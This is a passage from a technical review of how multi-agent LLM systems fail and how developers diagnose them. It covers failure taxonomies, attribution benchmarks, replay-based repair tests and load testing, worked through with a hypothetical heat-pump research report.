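MAST also covers few failures outside the agents. Li and colleagues mapped the GitHub failures to MAST and found no counterpart for 63% of them. Many of these involved tools, programming interfaces or infrastructure, such as when an agent sends a valid request but the outside service has changed. When 50 failures were read more closely, 78% had no counterpart, compared with 66% of the same 50 under the mapping, so the exact figure depends on how broadly one interprets each MAST failure mode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

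### What 3,211 failed debates add

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined how agents influence one another. Groups of three to seven agents usually answered a question separately, then read one another's answers, reasons and stated confidence before revising their own. Most debates had a five-round limit, after which a moderator chose the answer if the group still disagreed. The questions came from eight datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

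Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues chose six broad categories in advance, then had a model summarise each failed debate and suggest more specific labels. Software grouped similar suggestions and people removed duplicates, which left 26 specific labels. The team also labelled 500 successful debates to see which errors distinguished failed debates from successful ones.

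| Broad category | What goes wrong | All 3,211 failed debates | Failed debates without programming | Successful debates without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group does not repair an error or keep a correction | 95% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | The group agrees too soon or settles badly | 83% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | Roles, rules or the moderator make matters worse | 53% | 53% | 14% |
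| Tool and evidence use | Agents miss, misread or do not share evidence | 45% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the task or reasons badly | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents do not respond properly to one another | 14% | 18% | 35% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful ones contained an error of some kind. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a better one. It occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

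Some of this difference comes from the method. The model labelling failed debates was told that they had failed and asked to explain why, while the one labelling successes was not told the outcome. For this reason, the paper interprets only the large gaps. A failure to recover is also partly defined by a wrong final answer. Pitre and colleagues still find errors in many successful runs, so a developer who finds a mistake in a bad heat-pump report may find the same mistake in several good ones.

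Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. An initially correct minority lost more often in larger groups, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three. The share of debates that reached a correct final answer despite a wrong initial majority was also lower, at 2.5% with seven agents compared with 7.9% with three. Debate also made agents more confident, whether or not they were right. Average confidence, on a 0–100 scale, rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a correct one.

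The labels had a larger human check than MAST's. Three people read each of 200 failed debates and described what went wrong before seeing the categories. Of the errors they named, 98.1% fit a broad category and 93.4% fit a fine label. When they then used the list, the labels two people shared made up 82% of all the broad labels either person used and 73% of the fine ones. Unlike kappa, this measure does not correct for chance agreement.

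The model labels were less stable in a later part of the study. Two runs of an automatic annotator, using almost the same definition of premature consensus, agreed on 81.2% of debates (kappa = 0.62).

All the debating agents used open-weight models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters. Pitre and colleagues did not study agents that collaborate through shared files or long sequences of tool calls. Their percentages are most relevant to the group conversation described at the start and less so to the research assistant, whose workers never see one another's findings.

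### How many failed runs to read

Pitre and colleagues also measured how quickly a smaller sample would reveal their categories. They drew random samples of failed debates and counted how many of the final labels appeared.

| Failed debates sampled | Broad categories found | Fine labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |

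Simple probability explains the pattern. If a problem occurs in a proportion p of failed runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The rarest broad category occurred in 14.2% of failed debates, so a sample of 50 failures would almost certainly include it. A problem that occurs in 1% of failures has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, and a developer would need about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Pitre and colleagues found sycophancy, in which an agent simply defers to others, in one of 3,211 debates.

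The experiment tested whether known labels would reappear, and recognising a known label is easier than inventing one. A developer reading 50 traces without a list of labels might notice a problem but not recognise it as a separate category. Still, 50 failed runs are a sensible first target for the research assistant. If it fails on 5% of requests, collecting 50 failures will take about 1,000 runs and a grader to identify them. Later reading should focus on rare failures with serious consequences, since random samples will contain few of them.

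### Better models or better organisation

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures they found. They compare agent teams with human organisations, where capable people can still fail badly if the structure is flawed. The ChatDev experiments partly support this argument, since results improved without a change of model. In a later post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues report a 53% gain in another system, also with the same model, after they replaced a redundant agent with one the system lacked and gave the agents better memory.

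These experiments show that organisation matters, but not what a better model would have achieved with the old organisation. In another test, ChatDev had to write a word game that picks a new five-letter word each day. It used a short fixed list of words, and did so again after the researchers explicitly told it not to. Cemri and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the system's design, but a stronger model might have followed the instruction.

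Failures that persist as models change are stronger evidence for the role of organisation. Jarmak cites results from OpenRCA, which tests whether systems can find the causes of cloud failures. The systems made the same main kinds of mistake at every level of model capability. *OrchestraBench* (2026) deliberately introduced faults and found that none of three models recovered from two of the hidden kinds, such as misleading material in the context.

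The case for better models rests mainly on a comparison of three models by Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. They used MAST to label 310 runs in which an agent looked for the causes of computer outages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the rates of incorrect checks for the same models.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
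|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall (share of the true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Failed runs with incorrect checks | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Successful runs with incorrect checks | 14% | 43% | 50% |

The best model had fewer problems per failed run and never lost its history, but its failed runs usually included an incorrect check. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the developer require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish. Repeated steps, by contrast, were common in both successful and failed Gemini runs. An agent may need to look at the same measurement twice to see whether a repair has worked.

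The counts of failure modes do not compare the models on equal work, because a strong model's failed runs tend to come from harder tasks. The system was also built around an agent and its tools, and not clearly around a team. Yet the annotators often marked an agent for acting against its own reasoning, which MAST classifies as misalignment between agents even though it can happen with only one agent. This mode makes up 13.2 of the category's 32.3 percentage points, so part of what MAST presents as a coordination problem may be a weakness of individual models.

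A direct test would run every organisation with every model on the same tasks. Pitre and colleagues come closest, with comparisons that changed one feature at a time. Giving agents access to relevant documents helped most, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require linking several facts. Neither going from three agents to seven nor giving agents explicit roles had a significant effect on the failure rate. Adding a supervisor made groups switch answers less often but did not reduce failures overall. Premature consensus, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not change significantly with team size, roles, supervision or choice of model.

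The evidence therefore does not support waiting for better models, or rearranging agents without targeting a particular failure. Better models probably reduce problems such as lost history, but checks that rely on an agent's own judgement remain weak even in the strongest model Sebin and colleagues compared, and no model can use evidence it never received. For the research assistant, having workers return footnotes along with figures is more promising than adding a second writer.

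### What labels leave unknown

None of these percentages measures how common a failure is in live use. Cemri and colleagues used benchmark tasks, Pitre and colleagues selected failed debates, and Li and colleagues could find only problems that someone had reported on GitHub. A developer is likely to report a broken programming interface because it stops the software, but a user may never notice a false comparison of heat pumps, which produces no error message. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the differences between their sources may reflect what people report rather than how often things go wrong.

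How well a label predicts failure also depends on the system's failure rate. Suppose persistent wrong framing occurs in 60% of failed runs and 8% of successful ones, as in the debates. In a system that fails half the time, 88% of the runs with this label will be failures. If only 2% of runs fail, that proportion drops to 13% (0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.08)), so most alarms based on the label would be false.

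Labels do not establish causes either. Pitre and colleagues found that agents were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result after the group had agreed too early. Early agreement may have made the agents careless, or a confusing question may have caused both problems. The team says its data cannot show which explanation is right.

The heat-pump run could receive three MAST labels, because the German worker withheld the footnote, the lead agent did not ask what the figures counted, and the checker's work was incomplete. All three labels would be correct, but they would not show the developer which change would have produced a sound report. Some newer datasets also identify the step at fault, and a developer can test that judgement by replay.

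## Experiments on locating and repairing the step at fault

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. In the first experiments, researchers gave models the logs of failed runs and compared the models' answers with experts' labels. Later experiments have also tested these answers by replaying a run with the suspected step changed.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. If agent i made a mistake at step t, let τ(i,t) be the run that follows when someone corrects that mistake and leaves all earlier steps unchanged. Then

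Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

The decisive error is the pair (i,t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i,t) = 1. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same definition.

The failed heat-pump run contains at least five candidates.

| Step | Mistake | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent writes the German brief | Asks only for a number | Ask what the number counts |
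| German worker writes its summary | Leaves out the footnote | Include the footnote |
| Lead agent merges the findings | Doesn't compare definitions | Send the workers back for definitions |
| Writer drafts the report | Compares unlike figures | Leave out the comparison |
| Citation checker reviews the report | Checks only the links | Check what each figure counts |

Any one of these five corrections would probably have saved the report, so Δ is 1 for each. The brief is the decisive error only because it came first. The formula assumes that a corrected run has one definite outcome, but the German worker might have ignored a better brief.

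### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks were questions that required browsing the web or reading files. A program assembled 126 of the systems, whose runs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents whose runs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed.

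GPT-4o then searched for the same agents and steps in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake and repeated this on that half until one step remained. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the user's question.

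| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it then had trouble picking out the step at fault. Even the best method for finding the step barely beat guessing. On the short runs, when GPT-4o did not have the right answer to the user's question, all three methods did worse than guessing. On the longest runs, with 93 steps or more, they almost never found the step.

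The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first, even though the individual diagnoses are unreliable.

### Fuller traces

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably from these logs.

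Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent coding system. Each trace includes the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results, and comes with software for running the system again. A diagnosing agent that could search the full traces identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the step at fault in 30.3%. When they removed everything except the outputs from the traces, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the diagnosing agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only slightly, to 33.3%.

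Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% when the error came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

Chen and colleagues also define the step at fault differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. In the heat-pump run, the lead agent was responsible for finding gaps before merging the findings, and the citation checker only for citations. Under this definition, the step at fault would be the merge rather than the brief. Because of such differences, TraceElephant's scores are not comparable with Who&When's.

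### Better models and better layouts

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) returned to Who&When, so its scores do show progress on the same data. One agent turns the log into a graph by grouping steps into actions and linking two actions when the later one reused something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. A second agent follows the links backwards from a suspicious action and checks the original log before moving the blame to an earlier step.

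The table gives step accuracy on the short runs when the right answer was not provided. Zhang and colleagues obtained the GPT-4o result, and Bakish and colleagues obtained the others.

| Model | Whole raw log | Log grouped by agent | Adaptive influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 48.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% |

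Most of the progress from GPT-4o to the best result came from a better model. Claude Opus 5 reached 46.4% by reading the raw log, and the graph added 8.8 points, or 11 of 125 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, the largest gain came from the much simpler change of grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which more than doubled their accuracy without adding any information. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may also have seen some of its labels in training.

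The graph method came within three steps of the labeled step in 84% of the short runs, but this is a loose test, because a window of three steps on either side can cover most of a ten-step run. On the longer Magentic-One runs, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 17 of 58 cases (29.3%) with the graph, compared with 13 when it read the raw log. Two earlier methods had already reached 29.3%. Building and checking the graph uses more tokens than reading the log, so the method makes most sense for failures where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

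### More than one defensible answer

A benchmark can label every error instead of choosing a single cause of failure. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) does this for 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format. About four-fifths of the traces came from a manager agent and a search agent answering research questions, and the rest from a single coding agent. Annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per trace, and recorded the location, type and severity of each.

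Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces for identifying both the location and the type of an error. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the models to process. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The labels also don't identify which error spoiled the result, so a developer with six errors in one trace still has to find that out.

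Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a dataset for which three hired experts marked every step they judged to have helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the agents should have worked. One expert might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

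MP-Bench therefore scores a ranking of steps instead of one answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that most experts marked come first. A model diagnoses each run three times, and the steps it names most often rank highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13. On runs from systems that a program had assembled, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. Asking three different models once each worked better than asking one model three times, with top scores of 0.50 on Magentic-One's runs and 0.82 on the others.

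These results lead In and colleagues to conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer. The experiment does not establish this, because it used newer models and different runs as well as a different score. Bakish and colleagues' results show that newer models do much better even when only one answer counts. Some of the disagreement among experts may also have a simpler cause, such as one of them overlooking a mistake in a long log. Still, if one expert in three would defend a different step, a model that names that step is not necessarily wrong.

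Labels are much more certain when researchers plant the errors themselves. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the dataset Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs with a planted error. However, a planted error may be easier to spot than one that an agent makes by itself.

### Replaying a recorded run

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a replay system called SymTrace. During the original run, it saves every call to a model or tool and its response. It also saves the order of the calls, which calls depended on which, and the run's task, starting state and configuration.

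SymTrace replays the run by restarting the real multi-agent software from the same starting state. It intercepts each model or tool call and compares it with the recorded call at that position. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded answer without contacting the model or tool. If they don't, the replay stops. At the suspected step, SymTrace applies the change, and from then on models and tools respond live.

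To test the lost footnote, the developer would replay the heat-pump run up to the model call in which the German worker wrote its summary. The Norwegian and French workers had already returned their first findings, so the replay would reproduce these exactly as recorded. The German worker would then write a new summary with an instruction to keep footnotes, and the other agents would continue live. Replay offers less control for testing the brief, because the lead agent wrote it in the first model call and everything after it would be live.

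Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 200 web tasks. They ran each task once on each of three systems, built on AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed and had complete records. Experts marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could act on the problem.

The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times. Plain reruns from the beginning reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts, and replay did so in 80.78%. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 41.42% of cases with plain reruns and 52.43% with replay.

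Replay did not reach 100% because the marked step and everything after it ran live. In the 71% of cases where SymTrace had only two or three recorded steps to reuse, replay beat plain reruns by about 10 percentage points, compared with 26 points when it could reuse at least nine. Outside services also changed between runs. In one replay, Wikipedia's rate limit blocked a request that had succeeded in the original run.

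### What a saved state can leave out

A replay can also go wrong when the saved state is missing information. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrated this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a benchmark whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and ran every copy onward with a fixed program in place of a model.

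The five copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The replay still looked reliable because the copies always agreed with one another. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all the differences disappeared.

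The experiment shows that comparing copies with one another is not a sufficient check. The final grade was the same in every case, so how often such gaps would change a diagnosis can't be determined from these results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the run without edits, measuring how often it matches the original, and publishing that rate. None of the earlier replay methods they examined included this check.

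### Repairs and lucky reruns

When a failed run succeeds after a developer changes something, the change may not be the cause. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. In a system this unstable, some failed runs will also succeed by luck when repeated.

A rerun can even be graded as correct without solving the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved lacked the necessary weather records. A rerun did not find them either, but it answered 30% from general knowledge of Chicago's weather, and the grader accepted this.

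To distinguish the effect of repair from chance, Luan and colleagues compared six ways of handling the 536 failures. In their targeted method, fixed rules and a model check for symptoms such as a broken constraint, repeated work or an unresolved tool error. SymTrace replays the run up to the suspected step, adds an instruction suited to the symptom, and lets the agents continue.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
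|---|---|---|
| Replay to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after the system reviews its own answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain full rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

Full reruns repaired at most 6.90% of the failures in three attempts, and adding advice was no better than trying again without it. One targeted change repaired almost three times as many, but still left about four in five failures unrepaired. The comparison with random steps makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, but it does not show whether the gain came from choosing the right step or from giving a useful instruction, because only the targeted method did either.

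Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure luck for each diagnosis separately. They restore the state before the suspected step, replace the agent's action with a corrected one and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which acts as a placebo. The effect of the repair is

share of successes with the corrected action − share of successes with the original action

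Their tests used single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, but the method does not depend on the number of agents. They kept only failures that recurred in fresh attempts and seldom went away after a restart near the beginning. Even so, 27.7% of these runs succeeded in the placebo test, which restarted them from a random step with the original action. Without this comparison, a worthless diagnosis would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

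One failed run shows how much the exact step can matter. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models proposed a better email at that step, and the run then succeeded five times out of five, but only once with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the run then failed all five times, but had succeeded three times with the original refund. A benchmark that accepts answers within one step of the label would count this harmful change as correct.

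Another safeguard is to require a repair to work twice, as *VERSE* (2026) does in a study of coding agents. If an unchanged run succeeds 28% of the time, it will succeed twice in a row by chance only about 8% of the time (0.28²). But the rule also rejects many useful repairs, since a change that raises the success rate to 60% would pass only 36% of the time.

A repair that beats the placebo may not be at the step that originally caused the failure. In the heat-pump run, a better instruction to the citation checker might fix the report even though the problem began with the brief. The checker could be the best place to make the change, because the same check would catch similar errors from other workers.

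### When several steps share the blame

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure the agent's chance of success at each point in the run rather than searching for a single faulty step. They restart the agent many times from a recorded point and count how often it succeeds. A mistake appears as a drop in that chance. In a failed run, the drops add up to the chance of success at the start, so they can assign each step a share of the total loss.

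The table applies this to the heat-pump run with invented figures.

| Point in the run | Chance of success from there | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | – | – |
| After the German brief | 0.45 | 0.25 | 36% |
| After the German summary | 0.15 | 0.30 | 43% |
| After the merge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% |
| After writing and checking | 0 | 0.05 | 7% |

The largest drop comes at the German summary. Which step is at fault in this run therefore depends on the criterion used. It is the brief under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the merge under Chen and colleagues', and the summary by the size of the drop. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the loss. No step does here, so they would call this failure "erosion".

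They measured such curves for 47 failed runs of a single coding agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. Four models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. The measured chance of success did not drop at 66% of the marked steps, and the models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. The researchers also measured 10 of the steps that a human expert had labelled, and found no drop at 5 of them.

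These figures probably make the labels look somewhat worse than they are. The labels were meant to mark the first mistake, which may not be the most damaging one. Shen and colleagues also used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a marked step, so few that a real drop from 50% to 40% would look like no drop about a third of the time. But the labels were also poor guides to where to restart a run. Restarting at points chosen from the curves would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the models' labels would have lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

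Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the French figure in the heat-pump report also came from the wrong year. Neither restoring the German footnote nor correcting the French year would fix both that error and the false comparison. Unless the agents repaired the remaining mistake themselves, the report would still be unsound after either correction, so the run would have no decisive error.

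*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, from game theory, to divide the credit in such cases. A correction's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the chance of success, averaged over every order in which the corrections could be made. In this example, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each gets half the credit. So far this use of it has been checked only on artificial examples with known causes.

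Measuring a whole curve would take too many tokens for most failures, but testing one suspected step is feasible. The research assistant's developer could replay the heat-pump run to the end of the German search 20 times, then continue ten of the replays with a corrected summary and ten with the original. Going by the token counts in the trace, each continuation would use about 95,000 tokens, so the test would use about as many as seven full runs. If the report were sound in eight of the ten runs with the corrected summary and two of the ten with the original, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the correction had no effect.

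## Load tests and deliberately injected faults

Evals usually run with enough capacity and working tools. A load test sends the research assistant many requests at once to measure how speed, cost and quality change. In a fault-injection test, the developer deliberately breaks part of the system, such as a tool or a message between agents, and observes how the rest responds.

### Why agent teams load a service differently from chat

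A chat message usually leads to one model call, while a request to an agent team can lead to dozens. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the calls per request in eight agent applications. Open Deep Research, which researches questions on the web, averaged 69.6 calls, and 5% of its requests needed about 144 or more. Magentic-One averaged 43.7, and LLMCompiler, a question-answering application, averaged 2.4.

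Many of these calls start together. Fan-out is the number of workers or calls that one request starts in parallel. Open Deep Research ran an average of 20.1 searches and summaries at a time. The research assistant's fan-out is only three, but if 100 people send requests in the same second, 300 workers will start searching at almost the same moment.

Each agent's model calls also get longer as it works, because each call usually resends the conversation so far. If a worker adds 5,000 tokens at each of ten steps, its last call has 50,000 input tokens, and the ten calls together have 275,000. Servers avoid most of this repeated processing with a prefix cache, which stores the processed form of earlier text. The cache works only while memory can hold the contexts of all the active runs.

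The agents usually share one account with a model provider, which limits how many calls or tokens the account can use per minute. One user's large request can therefore slow down another's small one. Retries make this worse. If the lead agent starts the worker three times, the worker calls the search tool three times each time, and the tool tries a broken page three times on each call, that page receives 27 requests. Restarting a long run from the beginning is also expensive, so Anthropic built its research system to resume from the point where an error occurred.

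### Load arithmetic

Little's law gives the average number of runs in progress in a stable system. It multiplies the arrival rate by the average duration, so if 2 requests arrive each second and each takes 300 seconds,

2 × 300 = 600 runs in progress

In the heat-pump trace, the agents did 440 seconds of work in a 300-second run. At 2 requests a second, an average of 880 agents would be working at once. If congestion stretched the runs to 450 seconds, 900 runs would be in progress at the same request rate. If requests arrive faster than the system can finish them, the number of runs in progress keeps growing, and the law no longer gives a fixed answer.

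Parallel work makes rare delays common. Suppose a request starts 20 workers, each with a 1% chance of being slow, and the lead agent waits for all of them. The chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If each of the research assistant's three workers is slow on 1% of jobs, about 3% of requests will be slow. To keep slow requests down to 1% with 20 workers, each worker could be slow only once in about 2,000 jobs. These figures assume that delays are independent. If a slow search engine delays all 20 workers together, fewer requests are affected, but all 20 results arrive late in each of them.

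The heat-pump run used 278,000 tokens. Suppose the agents read 268,000 of these and wrote 10,000, and that 200,000 of the tokens they read were in the cache. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read, $0.30 per million read from the cache and $15 per million written, one run costs

0.068 × $3 + 0.2 × $0.30 + 0.01 × $15 ≈ $0.41

| | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 278,000 | 278 million |
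| Cost with the cache | $0.41 | $414 |
| Cost if the cache fails | $0.95 | $954 |

If the account's limit is 20 million tokens a minute, 1,000 runs started at once will take at least 14 minutes instead of five. The same limit allows about 72 runs a minute, or 1.2 a second, so the system could not sustain the 2 requests a second in the first calculation.

These sums use the assistant's own trace because general multipliers, such as Anthropic's figure of about 15 times the tokens of a chat, are a poor guide to a particular system. Tokens may not be the main expense. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated costs for ten agent applications at public cloud prices. Rented computing environments made up over 99% of the cost of one application, which runs machine-learning experiments. Such environments keep costing money while an agent waits for its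 model to respond. *KAIROS* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that agents use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a single-turn query.

### How to run a load test

The test should contain a realistic mix of small and large tasks. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a production platform for general-purpose agents. The median session made only two requests, but the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests. A load test built from typical sessions would therefore leave out more than half of the load. The research assistant's mix should include one-line questions, three-country comparisons and a few tasks that lead to many rounds of searching.

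Next, the developer decides which parts of the system to run live. Live agents make comparisons noisy. Wang and colleagues ran a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed. Each request took 17.0 model calls on average, but the count for the same request differed between the two runs by an average of 12.9. Average response time was 25% lower in the second run, although nobody had changed the server. A developer who had changed a setting between the runs might have credited that change with the improvement.

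XPerf, their load-testing tool, avoids this by replaying recorded runs. It sends the server the recorded inputs, makes it produce outputs of the recorded length or the exact recorded text, and waits as long as each tool originally took. Each call starts once the calls it depends on have finished, so a faster server receives the next call sooner. In tests, the replayed requests' total times differed from the originals by less than 3% on average. *TokenCake* (2025) describes a similar preparation for an application with 11 types of agent. Its developers first ran the application with live tools and recorded the tools' outputs and response times.

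The arrival rate should then rise in steps, each long enough for the number of active runs to settle. Half an hour per step is reasonable for five-minute runs. New requests should keep arriving even when the system slows down, as they do when users act independently. If the test instead keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, it sends a new one only when an old one finishes, so the backlog that real users would create doesn't build up. After the highest step, the developer should return to the normal rate and keep measuring for an hour, because some systems do not recover from a surge.

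The results below are invented to show why the developer has to measure speed, errors, quality and cost together. The account has the same limit as above, 20 million tokens a minute.

| Requests per second | Median time | Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | Runs with a rate-limit error | Sound reports | Cost per run | Cost per sound report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 s | 420 s | 0% | 80% | $0.41 | $0.52 |
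| 1.0 | 310 s | 480 s | 3% | 79% | $0.41 | $0.52 |
| 1.5 | 280 s | 700 s | 40% | 55% | $0.33 | $0.60 |

At the highest rate, fewer reports are sound, but the median run is faster and the average run costs less, because workers that hit the limit stop and return nothing. A developer who looked only at the time and cost columns would conclude that the system was handling the load well. Grading about 50 reports per step is enough to detect the drop in sound reports.

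At these prices, three half-hour steps would cost about $2,000 in tokens. Simulating the model responses avoids most of that expense but also leaves out some of what the test should measure.

### What simulated responses hide

A recorded answer can't get worse under load, so a replay provides no evidence about how load affects quality. Recorded agents also can't react to what happens during the test. A live worker whose search times out may rephrase the query and search three more times, which adds to the load when the search engine is already overloaded.

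A load test that simulates tools can miss a bottleneck in the real ones. By default, XPerf assumes tool times do not depend on the load, and it deliberately leaves out the machines that run the agents' code and tools. Yet Chang and colleagues found that in five of their ten applications, tools and their environments took most of the time or about as much time as the model. A typical working environment used about 0.8 GB of memory at its peak, but one running software tests used 28 GB. A server that handles 50 typical sessions could therefore run out of memory when a few of them start running software tests at the same time.

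The choice of requests affects how well caches work. In a production search application that Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of the distinct queries recurred, and these made up 67.3% of all search calls. If every request in the research assistant's load test is different, the search engine will do more work than in live use. If the test sends the heat-pump request 1,000 times, the search engine will do less, since nearly every page will already be in the cache.

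Replay is a sensible way to compare servers and settings, and a smaller test with live models and tools can then measure quality. If the live test sends heavy traffic to outside websites, it needs permission from their owners.

### A surge that does not end

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* that a short surge can disable a service for much longer than the surge lasts. They replayed 216 recorded runs of coding agents against the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using one H100 graphics processor (GPU) to read prompts and another to write answers. At 3.3 new sessions a minute, the server used only a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts, and the median wait for the first word of an answer was 0.2 seconds.

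When the arrival rate rose by 33% for ten minutes, the server recovered within twenty minutes. When the rate doubled for ten minutes and then returned to normal, the median wait reached about 60 seconds. Useful output over the next hour fell to 17 sessions, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The server still completed 80% as many model calls as it would have without the surge, so a chart of completed calls would have greatly understated the problem.

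The cause was a feedback loop. Slower calls made sessions last longer, so by Little's law more of them were active at once. Their combined contexts no longer fitted in the cache, so the server had to reprocess old text, which slowed the calls further. The share of text it could reuse fell from 95% to 27%.

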